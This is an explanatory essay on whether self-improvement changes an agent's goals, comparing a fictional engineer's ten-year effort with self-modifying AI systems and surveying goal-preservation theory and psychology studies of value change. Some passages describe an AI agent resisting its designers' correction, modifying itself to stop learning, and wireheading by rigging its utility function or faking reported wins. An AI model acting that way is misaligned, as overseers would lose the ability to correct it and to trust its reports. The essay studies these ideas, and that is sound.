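# Does self-improvement change what one wants? The human case and the machine case

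## What is being compared when a person and a machine improve themselves?

Self-improvement is a change an agent makes to itself so that it becomes more capable or better by its own standards. People do it when they study, practise or break a habit. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a version of it by rewriting their own instructions, code or numerical parameters. An agent usually improves itself to serve some aim, but it is also changing the thing that has the aim, so the improved agent may not want what the original wanted. Philosophers and psychologists have asked whether this happens in people, and AI researchers ask whether it happens in machines, often using examples from human life.

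Suppose Ana grew up in a village on a river, where people drown trying to cross, and she wants a footbridge there. At nineteen she knows nothing about bridges, officials ignore her, and she seldom finishes what she starts. So she studies engineering, learns to persuade officials, and trains herself to be disciplined. Ten years later she could get a bridge built, and the question is whether she still wants to.

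Ana is fictional, an invention that gives the whole discussion one example to come back to.

### What Ana wants, and what she wants it for

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Ana's engineering degree is instrumental, because if somebody gave her a finished bridge, this plan would give her no reason to sit the exams. Her wish that people stop drowning looks final, since she does not want this as a means to anything else.

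The bridge itself is harder to classify. At nineteen Ana talks about the bridge and safety as if they were one thing. The bridge may be a final goal of hers or a means so familiar that she has never considered what it is for, and she probably could not say which.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applies the same distinction to machines. He argues that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, but has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Preventing these changes is called goal preservation, or goal-content integrity.

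An agent's values are its final goals and standards, together with the weight it gives to each. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become coherent, uses the word only for concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, such as freedom or love. The weights matter because a person can keep all her final goals and still act quite differently once their order of importance changes.

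### Five ways it can turn out

Here is Ana at twenty-nine, in five versions:

1. She wants the bridge as before, and she starts building.
2. She wants the bridge but has changed her plan. She used to imagine timber and a village collection. Now she has in mind steel cable and a regional grant.
3. She realises that what she wanted was a safe crossing. A ferry would do, and it could run next month.
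4. She still wants the bridge, but newer concerns outweigh it. She has a research career and a daughter, and the bridge keeps slipping to next year.
5. She no longer cares. Someone mentions the river and she changes the subject.

Switching from timber to steel cable leaves Ana's values alone. She learned something about loads and money, and she swapped one means for another.

The ferry is a harder case. Ana has dropped what she said she wanted, and a friend from the village could reasonably think that engineering school had changed her. But if her final goal was always a safe crossing, the bridge was only a means, and she has changed her *belief* about her own goal. Bostrom makes this distinction too. He suggests that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and that one reason may be that they do not know precisely what those goals are, so they want their beliefs about them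 to stay open to correction. If, however, the younger Ana wanted the bridge for itself, with her drowned brother's name on it, then she has lost a final goal, even if she now says she always meant a safe crossing.

When newer concerns outweigh the bridge, Ana's values have changed, even though she can sincerely say that she never stopped wanting it. She has acquired new final goals, or she weighs her old ones differently. But if she turns to digging wells because she learns that dirty water kills more villagers than the river does, only her beliefs have changed. She still cares about the villagers' lives as much as she always did.

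Ceasing to care about something is the clearest change of values, except when the thing mattered only as a means and is no longer needed. If the whole village has moved uphill and nobody crosses the river any more, Ana can stop caring about the bridge without any change in what she wants for its own sake.

A rough test for these cases is whether the nineteen-year-old Ana would make the same switch if she were told everything the older Ana knows. If she would, a change of belief explains the switch. If she would still refuse, the older Ana has different values. The test is imperfect because ten years of experience is not just a list of facts, and taking it all in might itself change what the younger Ana cares about. Still, it tells us more than watching what Ana does, since no bridge gets built in three of the five versions and a villager watching from the bank could not tell those three apart.

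"Value change" covers any change in an agent's values, good or bad, chosen or not. Value drift is a change that the agent did not choose and would not have approved beforehand. Growth is value change for the better, though philosophers dispute what standard to judge this by. In an example from Bostrom, someone who does not much like children decides to have one, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. Her values change, but this is clearly not drift, because she foresees the new final goal and chooses to acquire it.

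### How people improve themselves

Ana's studies and her practice in persuasion add to her knowledge and skill. Her discipline is part of her habits and character. It changes what she does when she is tired or bored, in every part of her life, and she couldn't replace it by looking up facts.

Discipline also makes the rest of Ana's programme go faster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing between an agent getting better at a task and expanding its capacity to improve. He meant the distinction for machines, but it fits Ana well. A course in statics helps her with bridges, while discipline helps her finish that course and whatever she takes up next.

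People can also work directly on their desires. Suppose Ana notices that she enjoys the officials' flattery and has begun to chase it, so she tries to want it less. Bostrom describes a similar case, an agent whose final goals include becoming the type of agent that acts from compassion. The purpose in both cases is to change what the agent values. When Ana studies or trains herself to get up early, any change in her values is a side effect that she may not notice.

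### How machines improve themselves

Most systems that do this today are built on language models. A language model is a neural network trained on text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers add written instructions (the system prompt), often a store of memories, and ordinary code (the scaffold) that gives the model its tasks and runs its tools. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own workings, whether or not the change is an improvement. Such a system can modify itself in four ways.

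**Editing its instructions or memory.** Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to draft a new one, try it out in test conversations, and then either adopt it or stop. The weights stayed as they were. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) works at a similar level. It develops an AI persona together with the persona's simulated surroundings, and it expressly makes no claim to improve the weights or modify the code. (The "growth" in that title carries no verdict that the persona's values get better.)

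**Rewriting the surrounding code.** This approach descends from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) explains that practical systems test rewrites instead of requiring proof. One of its examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolves coding agents around a language model that never changes.

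**Retraining the network.** In SEAL, a system Zhang and Li also describe, the model writes its own practice material and chooses the training settings, and a standard training procedure then calculates how to change each weight. In two papers from November 2026, models change their own weights without any training. Zhang and Li had a model study its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, inspect its weights and write a program to alter them. Over five rounds, its accuracy on problems kept out of the process rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, though the fifth round produced no edit worth keeping. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 percentage points from one such edit. A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion parameters, also tried to improve itself but went from solving 47.5%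 of the problems to solving none.

**Building a successor.** A successor is the later version of an agent, or the new agent it builds, that results from an improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same. As an ordinary user, he tried the simplest version he could think of, asking an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tested several. His trial shows that the steps can run automatically, but the new model was far weaker than the one that built it, so it remains open whether a successor built this way can surpass its maker.

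All four count as self-modification. It is less obvious that they are self-improvement in the sense that fits Ana, which requires improvement "by its own standards". In Zhang and Li's experiment, the researchers chose what "better" meant. An edit survived only if it raised the score on 500 problems they had set aside, regardless of the model's own opinion of it. One of Stroganov's conditions came closer to Ana's situation, because the instructions left the meaning of "better" entirely to the model. Even there, it takes a further argument to show that what a model writes in its prompt is a standard it holds. The word "self" doesn't show that the standards are the model's own either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the word is purely structural in "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the process feeds back into itself, with no claim about a self in the philosopher's sense.

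The human kinds of self-improvement do not correspond to the machine kinds either. Ana's studies differ from retraining because a model in use normally stays frozen until someone starts a separate process to change it. Fan and colleagues point out that a human brain has no such division, since each success and failure alters the same brain that does the work. Ana therefore learns engineering with the same brain that holds her concern for the villagers, so her studies could affect that concern. A machine can gain a new memory file without any change to its weights.

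Building a successor has no good human counterpart. Ana might raise a daughter or train an apprentice, but neither would be Ana at twenty-nine. So "will it still want the same thing?" means different things for different modifications. For a new system prompt, the question is whether the new text overrides an aim the system already had, while for a successor it is whether the new system acquired the aim at all.

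### Arguing from one to the other

Writers have used the human case to support opposite conclusions about machines, and the physicist Tegmark (2014) presents both arguments in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He first asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. Nearly everyone would refuse. People protect what they care about, so it sounds plausible that a machine would protect its goals as it became more capable. But he also points out that children become much more intelligent as they grow up and do not always keep their childhood goals. If anything, he suspects, more intelligent people are more inclined to change their goals in response to new experience, though he offers this only as a hint.

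Others have taken up the second argument. The philosopher Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, holds that an AI which, like human beings, develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal. He claims that this is possible in principle and doesn't address whether anyone can build such a system today. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that intelligence and new information change what people find rewarding, and suggests that a machine might similarly redefine the objective its programmers gave it. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* lists the messiness of human motivation among four possible weaknesses in the theory that predicts goal preservation, but judges the criticisms far from conclusive.

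Tegmark's two observations about people are compatible. The implant question is about choosing whether to accept a sudden change whose effects the person knows in advance. It is also a loaded example, since most people would refuse out of horror at the killing, without a thought for preserving goals in general. The remark about childhood is about an outcome. Children who stop wanting to be astronauts never approved that change beforehand. Ana could refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to the river and still be indifferent to it at forty. Likewise, a machine might refuse every change that it expected to alter its goals and still have them altered by changes whose effects it failed to foresee.

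Counting resemblances between people and machines will not show which human fact should guide expectations about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. Such an argument usually gives its conclusion some support, but never certainty. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid these arguments out as a table with a column for each system. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes two sorts of relation in her scheme. Horizontal relations link the two columns, as when Ana and the machine both learn or both plan. Vertical relations connect features within a single column. A later philosopher, Paul Bartha, objected that Hesse's approach relies too heavily on the horizontal relations, and he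 built his own account around the vertical ones.

For Ana and the machine, the vertical relation that matters is causal. Something about improving herself, or about the ten years it took, made Ana keep her goal or lose it, and her case is evidence about a machine only if the same cause is at work there. If she stopped caring because she had a daughter, moved to the capital and grew tired of funerals, her indifference gives no reason to expect the same of a program that rewrites its own code, since the program does none of these things. If she stopped because study convinced her that the goal rested on a mistake, the same could happen to anything that learns. Tegmark imagines a machine with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven, which then comes to understand human consciousness completely and discovers that there are no souls. Totschnig's argument also has this better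 form, because he names a general understanding of the world as the cause that he thinks people and machines would share.

The argument from human loyalty has to meet the same demand. People become attached to traits that were at first only useful to them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of curiosity, a shortcut for calculating which information is worth having that humans came to value for its own sake. A machine without that attachment might remove its curiosity once it could do the calculation directly. If Ana would refuse a pill that ended her curiosity, and her reason is that she likes being curious, we can't use her refusal to predict what that machine would do.

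## Why would someone who wants an outcome go on wanting it while improving?

The best-known argument for goal preservation holds that anyone who wants an outcome, and can predict what a change to herself would do, has a practical reason to go on wanting it. The argument does not rely on attachments such as Ana's fondness for her own curiosity, so if it is right, it applies to a chess program as well as to Ana.

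The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification. Bostrom (2012) recast these drives as instrumental goals, useful for achieving almost any final goal.

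### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. The agent wants some outcome that lies in the future. Ana wants a bridge, and there is no bridge yet.
2. Whether the outcome comes about depends partly on what the agent does later. Hardly anyone else is trying to build this bridge.
3. What the agent does later depends on what it wants at that time. An Ana who has stopped caring about the river will not spend her evenings on grant applications.
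4. So the outcome is usually more likely if the agent goes on wanting it.
5. The agent judges its options by what it wants now, and changing its own goal is one of those options.

So the agent has a reason to turn down a change that would remove its goal. Wanting the bridge is enough to give Ana that reason, even if she doesn't treasure her aim or think of it as part of who she is.

Ana's reason to keep caring also gets stronger as she improves. The village would lose very little if she stopped caring at nineteen, when she couldn't have built anything, but it would probably lose a bridge if she stopped at twenty-nine.

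*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the fifth step with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, whose final goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard the old goal will probably look better.

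Yudkowsky illustrates the same step with a human example, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some if he took it. He gives no weight to the fact that he would be content with the killings afterward.

As with Tegmark's brain implant, horror at killing may explain much of our agreement with Gandhi. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, avoids this problem with the example of a chess robot that someone tries to alter so that it also values playing checkers. Checkers isn't horrible, but the robot would resist the change because it would then play less chess.

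Omohundro's machines have clearer goals than Ana does. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) explains why he expects a system that improves itself to want to clarify its goals. If it wants to play both chess and checkers, it has to decide how much each is worth whenever they conflict. It can do this with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Ana has no such rule, and if she held too firmly to her wish for a bridge, which is only a means, she might reject a ferry that would have given her what she really wanted.

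### When giving up a goal helps to achieve it

The fourth step is qualified by "usually", and both Omohundro and Bostrom describe cases in which an agent serves its goal best by changing it. Miller and colleagues list three from Omohundro's 2008 paper. An agent may have preferences about the form of its own utility function, it may find that storing the function uses a lot of resources, or other agents may treat it better if it has different goals and they know it.

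Bostrom's list is similar. His agent that wants to become compassionate has a final goal about its own goals, so it wants to change them. He also allows an agent to delete part of its goals if the storage that part takes up would probably be more useful for something else. For instance, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once someone proves the conjecture, the second wish no longer affects what the agent does, and deleting it frees memory. Finally, other agents may be able to see what an agent wants, and may trust it more or less as a result.

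The social cases are the most important because they can lead an agent to change goals that still affect what it does. Miller and colleagues begin with a machine that promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can work this out beforehand, so she has no reason to be nice. The machine would do better if it could visibly change its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly lower its utility, because Alice would then believe the promise.

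Blackmail has the same structure. Suppose a contractor threatens to wreck Ana's half-finished bridge unless she pays him. If all she wants is the bridge, she will pay whenever paying makes the bridge more likely, and the contractor knows this. But if she really came to hate giving in to threats more than losing the bridge, and everyone in the district knew it, he would have no reason to threaten her. Her original aim therefore gives her a reason to acquire a second final aim, even though the new aim could later make her sacrifice the bridge. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that does this by giving itself an enormous penalty for ever yielding to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers the change is real.

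Three conditions probably hold in most cases where an agent would choose to change what it wants: it expects to do better by its *old* utility function if it changes, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it wants. The last condition is hard to meet. A person can hardly prove that she has stopped fearing a threat, and a machine would have to make its code readable enough for others to check.

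All of this is consistent with the fifth step. The machine that makes itself immune to blackmail still judges the change by its present goal and finds it worth making. The fourth step fails here, because keeping the goal unaltered makes the outcome less likely.

How often an agent fails to keep its goals depends on the other agents it deals with. Self-Aware Systems calls the situations in which systems will want to change their goals rare and artificial. It adds that pressure might also change a system's goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Miller and colleagues expect goal changes to be common wherever several powerful agents have to deal with one another. In their motivating story, competition among thousands of machines forces each survivor to trade away a little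 more of its original goal, until paperclips are only a small part of what the paperclip maker values. They don't estimate how likely such a world is. But they agree that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change, because it would not need anybody's trust.

After the machine in the story changes its goals, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to change them back, and it uses considerable computing power to search for one. This follows from the argument for goal preservation. An agent has reason to protect whatever it currently wants, so the machine now has the same reason to defend its new goals that it once had to defend the old ones.

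### Scoring the future by present aims or later ones

The fifth step contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose a hypnotist offers to replace Ana's wish for a bridge with an easy aim, such as owning a comfortable chair. The bridge has a 60% chance of being built if she keeps her aim and a 5% chance if she swaps it, since someone else might still build it. If she swaps, she is also certain to get the chair. If an aim scores 1 when she achieves it and 0 when she doesn't, her expected score is the probability that she succeeds.

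Judged by her present aim, keeping it scores 0.60 and swapping it scores 0.05, so she sends the hypnotist away. But she could also score each future by the aim she would hold in it. Keeping her aim still scores 0.60, because she would still want the bridge, but swapping it scores 1, because she would want a chair and have one. The two calculations use the same predictions about the world but lead to opposite choices.

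Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a set of theorems about this difference in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each time step, their model agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. In a second version, it instead chooses its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. The agent can make any change to itself or none. Each step earns a score from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

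Call the agent's first utility function u₁, the one it picks for the second step u₂, and so on. An agent that judges everything by its present aim tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁(step 1) + γ·u₁(step 2) + γ²·u₁(step 3) + …

An agent that judges each future by the aim it will then hold tries to maximise

u₂(step 1) + γ·u₃(step 2) + γ²·u₄(step 3) + …

In the second sum, the agent can choose the scoring functions. If it picks one that gives 1 to everything that could happen, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the total is 10, and no plan can score higher. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic, and they prove that always making this change is an optimal policy for it.

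Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that makes its own utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would type that command, and then it would only have to make sure that nobody changed the function back. It would no longer care how it played chess.

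The agent that uses the first sum would refuse. If it typed the command, its later self would have no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one, so it would win fewer games, and its present function rewards winning. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic because it scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how its later self would behave.

An agent that the paper calls ignorant gets the second part wrong. It scores futures by its present goal, but it predicts them as if it would keep acting as it does now, whatever it did to itself. An ignorant Ana would assume that she'd keep applying for grants after hypnosis, so she would give both options 0.60 and be indifferent to hiring the hypnotist.

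| How Ana scores her options | Keep the aim | Swap the aim | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her present aim, foreseeing how she would act | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |
| By the aim she would hold later | 0.60 | 1.00 | Swaps it |
| By her present aim, assuming she would act as before | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its original utility function, every later version of it will too. To prove this, suppose the current version acts optimally but chooses a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise next. By the original function, choosing that successor would score lower than staying the same, so the current version would not be acting optimally, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it.

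An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proves that an agent will not modify itself if it judges by its present utility function and changes only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues dropped the requirement of strict gain. Their agent may choose freely between options it rates equally, so it may modify itself for no reason, but only in ways that are no worse by its original utility function.

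The theorem therefore guarantees that later versions will serve the original goal just as well, but not that they will still want it. They could want something else, as long as their behaviour was equally good by the original goal. Suppose Ana wants there to be a bridge, and that if she became vain she would build exactly the same bridge in order to see her name on it. Her values would change, but the bridge would still be built, so the argument gives her no reason to object to becoming vain.

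Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to perform well by their original utility function, since that is what these agents optimise. The paper is useful for its contrast with the other two agents, which shows that intelligence alone does not lead an agent to preserve its goal. The agent must also foresee what a modification will do and judge the result by its current goal. If it judged by the goal it would have later, even a brilliant agent would set about replacing its current one.

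A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they wrote the wrong utility function. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it will have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Similarly, if Ana judged every future by her present guess about what the village needs, she would have a reason to stop asking the villagers.

The theorem doesn't cover another kind of cheating. The chess agent might keep its goal but tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Researchers call this wireheading. Miller and colleagues suggest that such an agent has not abandoned its goal, but that observers were wrong about what the goal was, because the agent only ever wanted a high internal score. Similarly, if Ana would be satisfied by a pill that made her *believe* the villagers were safe, she wanted peace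 of mind all along.

### Does anyone fail by dropping a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that abandoning it is irrational. Their argument is about means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends), not ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom need the argument for goal preservation to work with means-rationality alone, because they want it to apply to machines with any final goals, including pointless ones.

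One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday, when a friend offers her cake, she declines. She never seems to have failed to act on the goal while she had it, because there was no cake to eat on Monday night and eating cake was no longer her goal on Tuesday.

Another is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a simplified version of the example, the job takes two days, and on the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She paints all through the first day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she does something else. She took the means to her end for as long as she had it, and after that she had no end that required her to keep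 painting.

The natural reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something she wants, and she passes it up.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection, and they answer it by treating goals as a special case. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself today of something she will need tomorrow. If she threw her brushes into the river, she would wake up with a goal and no way to achieve it. But if she gave up the goal itself, she would wake up with nothing to fail at, even though the wall would still be half-painted.

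A critic of the paper responded that means-irrationality consists in passing up a means one knows to be necessary while still having the end. Marian does this on the first day, whatever happens on the second. Her irrationality doesn't depend on whether she fails, since a storm could make her fail even if she did everything right, and a neighbour could finish the wall even if she neglected it.

This response is convincing if wanting the wall blue means caring about the wall. On the first day, throwing away the brushes and letting the goal lapse would both leave the wall half-painted, so if one is a mistake given her present aim, the other is too. Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if having a goal only commits a person to a rule such as "as long as you have this end, take the means to it". People can satisfy that rule by giving up the end. Someone who intends to catch the early train,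 but finds they would have to get up at four, can drop that intention without being irrational.

Ana's present aim gives the swap 0.05 because it counts bridges. If it counted her own failures, the swap would look faultless, since she would never fail at anything she still wanted. Most people who want a bridge care about whether it gets built, and they would not be consoled to learn that its absence will no longer count as their failure.

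The timing argument resembles the hedonistic way of scoring because, in both, a future loss to the agent's current goal doesn't count against changing that goal. But a hedonistic agent wants to change its goal, whereas Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent that did so would not violate instrumental rationality. They don't predict that any agent will.

So even if Southan and colleagues are right, Ana may well keep her aim. But we could no longer infer that an agent will protect its goal just because it is rational. It could still protect its goal for other reasons. Gandhi may refuse his pill because he believes that killing is wrong, and Southan and colleagues allow that such a belief might give an agent a reason to avoid becoming a killer. But a theory meant to cover every possible machine can't assume that the machine believes anything is wrong.

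### Desires about outcomes and desires about conduct

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has pointed out that only desires about future outcomes resist change, which helps to sort these examples. The first step of the argument requires the agent to want something in the future, and not every desire is about the future.

Ana's desire to be honest could take two forms. She might want there to be as few lies as possible between her and the officials over the next ten years. This desire is about how the future goes, so it would give her a reason to refuse if a persuasion coach offered to make her a smooth liar. Or she might simply want not to lie in whatever conversation she is having. That desire may be just as strong and sincere, but it gives her no reason to refuse the coach, because it applies to what she says today and doesn't cover next year's conversations.

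Ronya's goal is ambiguous in the same way. If she wants to eat cake when it is in front of her, and has no view about cake in general, she loses nothing by dropping the goal on Monday. But if she wants to minimise the number of times she turns cake down, she can see on Monday night that keeping the goal leads to no refusals and dropping it leads to one. Southan and colleagues would still say that Tuesday's refusal is not a failure by *her* goal, but that is much easier to accept on the first reading than on the second.

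Marian's wall and Ana's bridge are outcomes. In these cases the delay objection seems right to me, whatever one calls the mistake, because the person deciding cares about a future state of the world and can see that one option makes it less likely.

 

The distinction matters for self-improvement because people and machines both have desires about conduct. If Ana's candour is only a desire about how to behave in the moment, goal preservation gives her a reason to keep it only as far as it helps to get the bridge built. A machine that wanted only to answer the question in front of it would have no such reason to resist retraining.

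### How often would an arbitrary agent keep its desires?

A few well-chosen examples can't establish Omohundro and Bostrom's claim, because it is about agents in general. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He treats her desires as a random draw. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a desirability score, every score has the same expected value, and the scores are independent of one another. He then asks which choices Sia is likely to make if she is perfectly rational.

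In his simplest case, Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, A and B. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose B. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Then she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she prefers A, so she has a reason to keep her desires, because she would choose B if she changed them. The other half she prefers B, and she will get it either way.

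Gallow then lets Sia also care about whether her desires change. She can now bring about three results: keeping her desires and taking A, keeping them and taking B, or changing them and taking B. Keeping her desires gives her the better of the first two, while changing them gives her only the third. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If her scores for the three results also come from the same continuous distribution, each result has a one-in-three chance of scoring highest, so she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

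That tendency is real but mild. It also comes from the number of options each choice leaves open, and Gallow finds that the same mechanism biases Sia towards choices that allow more choices later. It doesn't require her to care specially about her own desires.

In other decisions, wanting an outcome can be a reason to stop wanting it. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to push the left-hand of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right-hand button, and pushing that one changes her desires back. She can't pursue her goal without losing it for a while. Gallow thinks the mechanism behind his result is general enough to carry over to many other decisions, but he can't say that it holds in most of them because he has no way of assigning probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

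His other caution is that something useful to have may not be worth pursuing. He notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. The same can be true of keeping a goal. Ana could probably keep her wish for a bridge by never leaving the village and by avoiding any friend or hobby that might compete with it, but then she would never learn to build anything.

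Ana might also find a way to ensure that she builds the bridge even if she stops wanting it. Sia plans with the understanding that her later self will act on her changed desires. But Gallow also considers agents who can bind their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. If Ana at nineteen could sign a contract that forced her to build the bridge at twenty-nine, she would build it even if she had lost interest.

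### Changes that nobody foresees

In all these examples, the agent knows what it is choosing. Gandhi knows what the pill does, and the hypnotist tells Ana exactly which aim she will lose. Everitt and colleagues likewise assume in their model that the agent knows how each of its actions will modify it, and they describe relaxing that assumption as an important next step.

Engineering school comes with no such description. Suppose Ana judges the course only by her present aim and predicts that it will leave that aim unchanged. She gives it 0.60 and enrols. If ten years of study and city life will wear the aim away, the true figure is 0.05, and her commitment to the bridge does not correct the mistake. For this one change, she is in the same position as the ignorant agent. If she suspects the danger, she can take it into account, but she then has to decide whether to give up a useful improvement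 to avoid it.

Other changes happen without the agent deciding on them. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, not changes that others make to it. People's aims can also shift through work, friendship and habit, without their ever comparing the old aim with the new one. We can predict from the argument that Ana will refuse the hypnotist, but to predict what she will want after ten years of ordinary life, we need evidence about how people's values change.

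## Do people's values change when they improve themselves?

Adults' values usually change slowly, and people who choose a new career or degree tend to have values that fit it before they start. Psychologists have rarely followed anyone like Ana, who improves herself to bring about one particular outcome. They have followed people who train for a job, go to university, emigrate or grow older, so any prediction about Ana has to start from those studies.

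### What the questionnaires measure

Most of this research relies on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He sorted values into ten types by the motivation behind them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Self-direction means wanting to think and act independently. Benevolence means caring about people in one's own group, and universalism means caring about people outside it as well.

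Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, so that neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. Suppose Ana's boss tells her to sign off on a design she distrusts. Signing would serve conformity and security, which are neighbours, while refusing would serve self-direction, which lies across the circle from both.

Researchers measure these values with questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate items such as "authority" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants everyone to be treated justly, and say how much each person is like them. Because some people call everything important, researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from all her ratings, so that the scores show how she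 ranks the values relative to one another.

These scores measure how much weight Ana gives to some very general concerns, which is part of what "values" means for her. They reveal much less about her final goals. Her wish that villagers stop drowning would probably show up as benevolence or universalism, but no item is about drowning specifically. If she gave up on the village and devoted herself to orphans in the capital, her scores might not change at all.

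Even among general values, broad categories can hide detail. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a study that compared age differences in four broad categories, in Schwartz's ten values, and in twenty narrower values such as curiosity and creativity. The broad categories showed the familiar pattern of older people being more concerned with stability, but the narrower values showed more complicated and sometimes contradictory patterns.

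### A group can move while its members keep their places

Psychologists distinguish mean-level change, in which a group's average shifts, from rank-order change, in which people's positions relative to one another shift. If five students score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the importance of power and every score rises by one point during their degree, the average rises by a point, but the students stay in the same order. If instead the top and bottom students swap scores, the average stays at 3, although two people have changed a great deal.

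A retest correlation measures how closely people keep their positions relative to one another. It is 1 if everyone's relative position stays exactly the same, and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the later ones. The five students who all rose by a point would have a perfect correlation, so we also need the average change. The average isn't enough by itself, because it could stay the same if engineering school made half of Ana's class more public-spirited and the other half less so.

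Questionnaires are also noisy. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) cites a review in which retest correlations for values were around .90 over a month and .60 over two years in groups with no particular upheaval. Few people revise their priorities in a month, so much of the gap between .90 and 1 is probably measurement error.

### What happens to adults over the years

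Bardi and colleagues followed four groups of their own, and measured each group twice:

| Group | Interval | Values whose average rose | Values whose average fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 secondary-school pupils in and around Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | Power, achievement, self-direction | Benevolence, universalism |
| 129 first-year university students in England | 1 year | Power | Benevolence |
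| 119 first-year university students in England | 3 months | Universalism, power | None |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Hedonism | None |

The shifts were small. Power rose by about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual changes, both among the pupils and among the students who answered a year apart. Retest correlations ran from .48 to .76 in the three younger groups and from .26 to .58 among the Australian adults. But the adults waited longer between tests and used a different questionnaire, so we can't conclude that adults' values are less stable than teenagers'.

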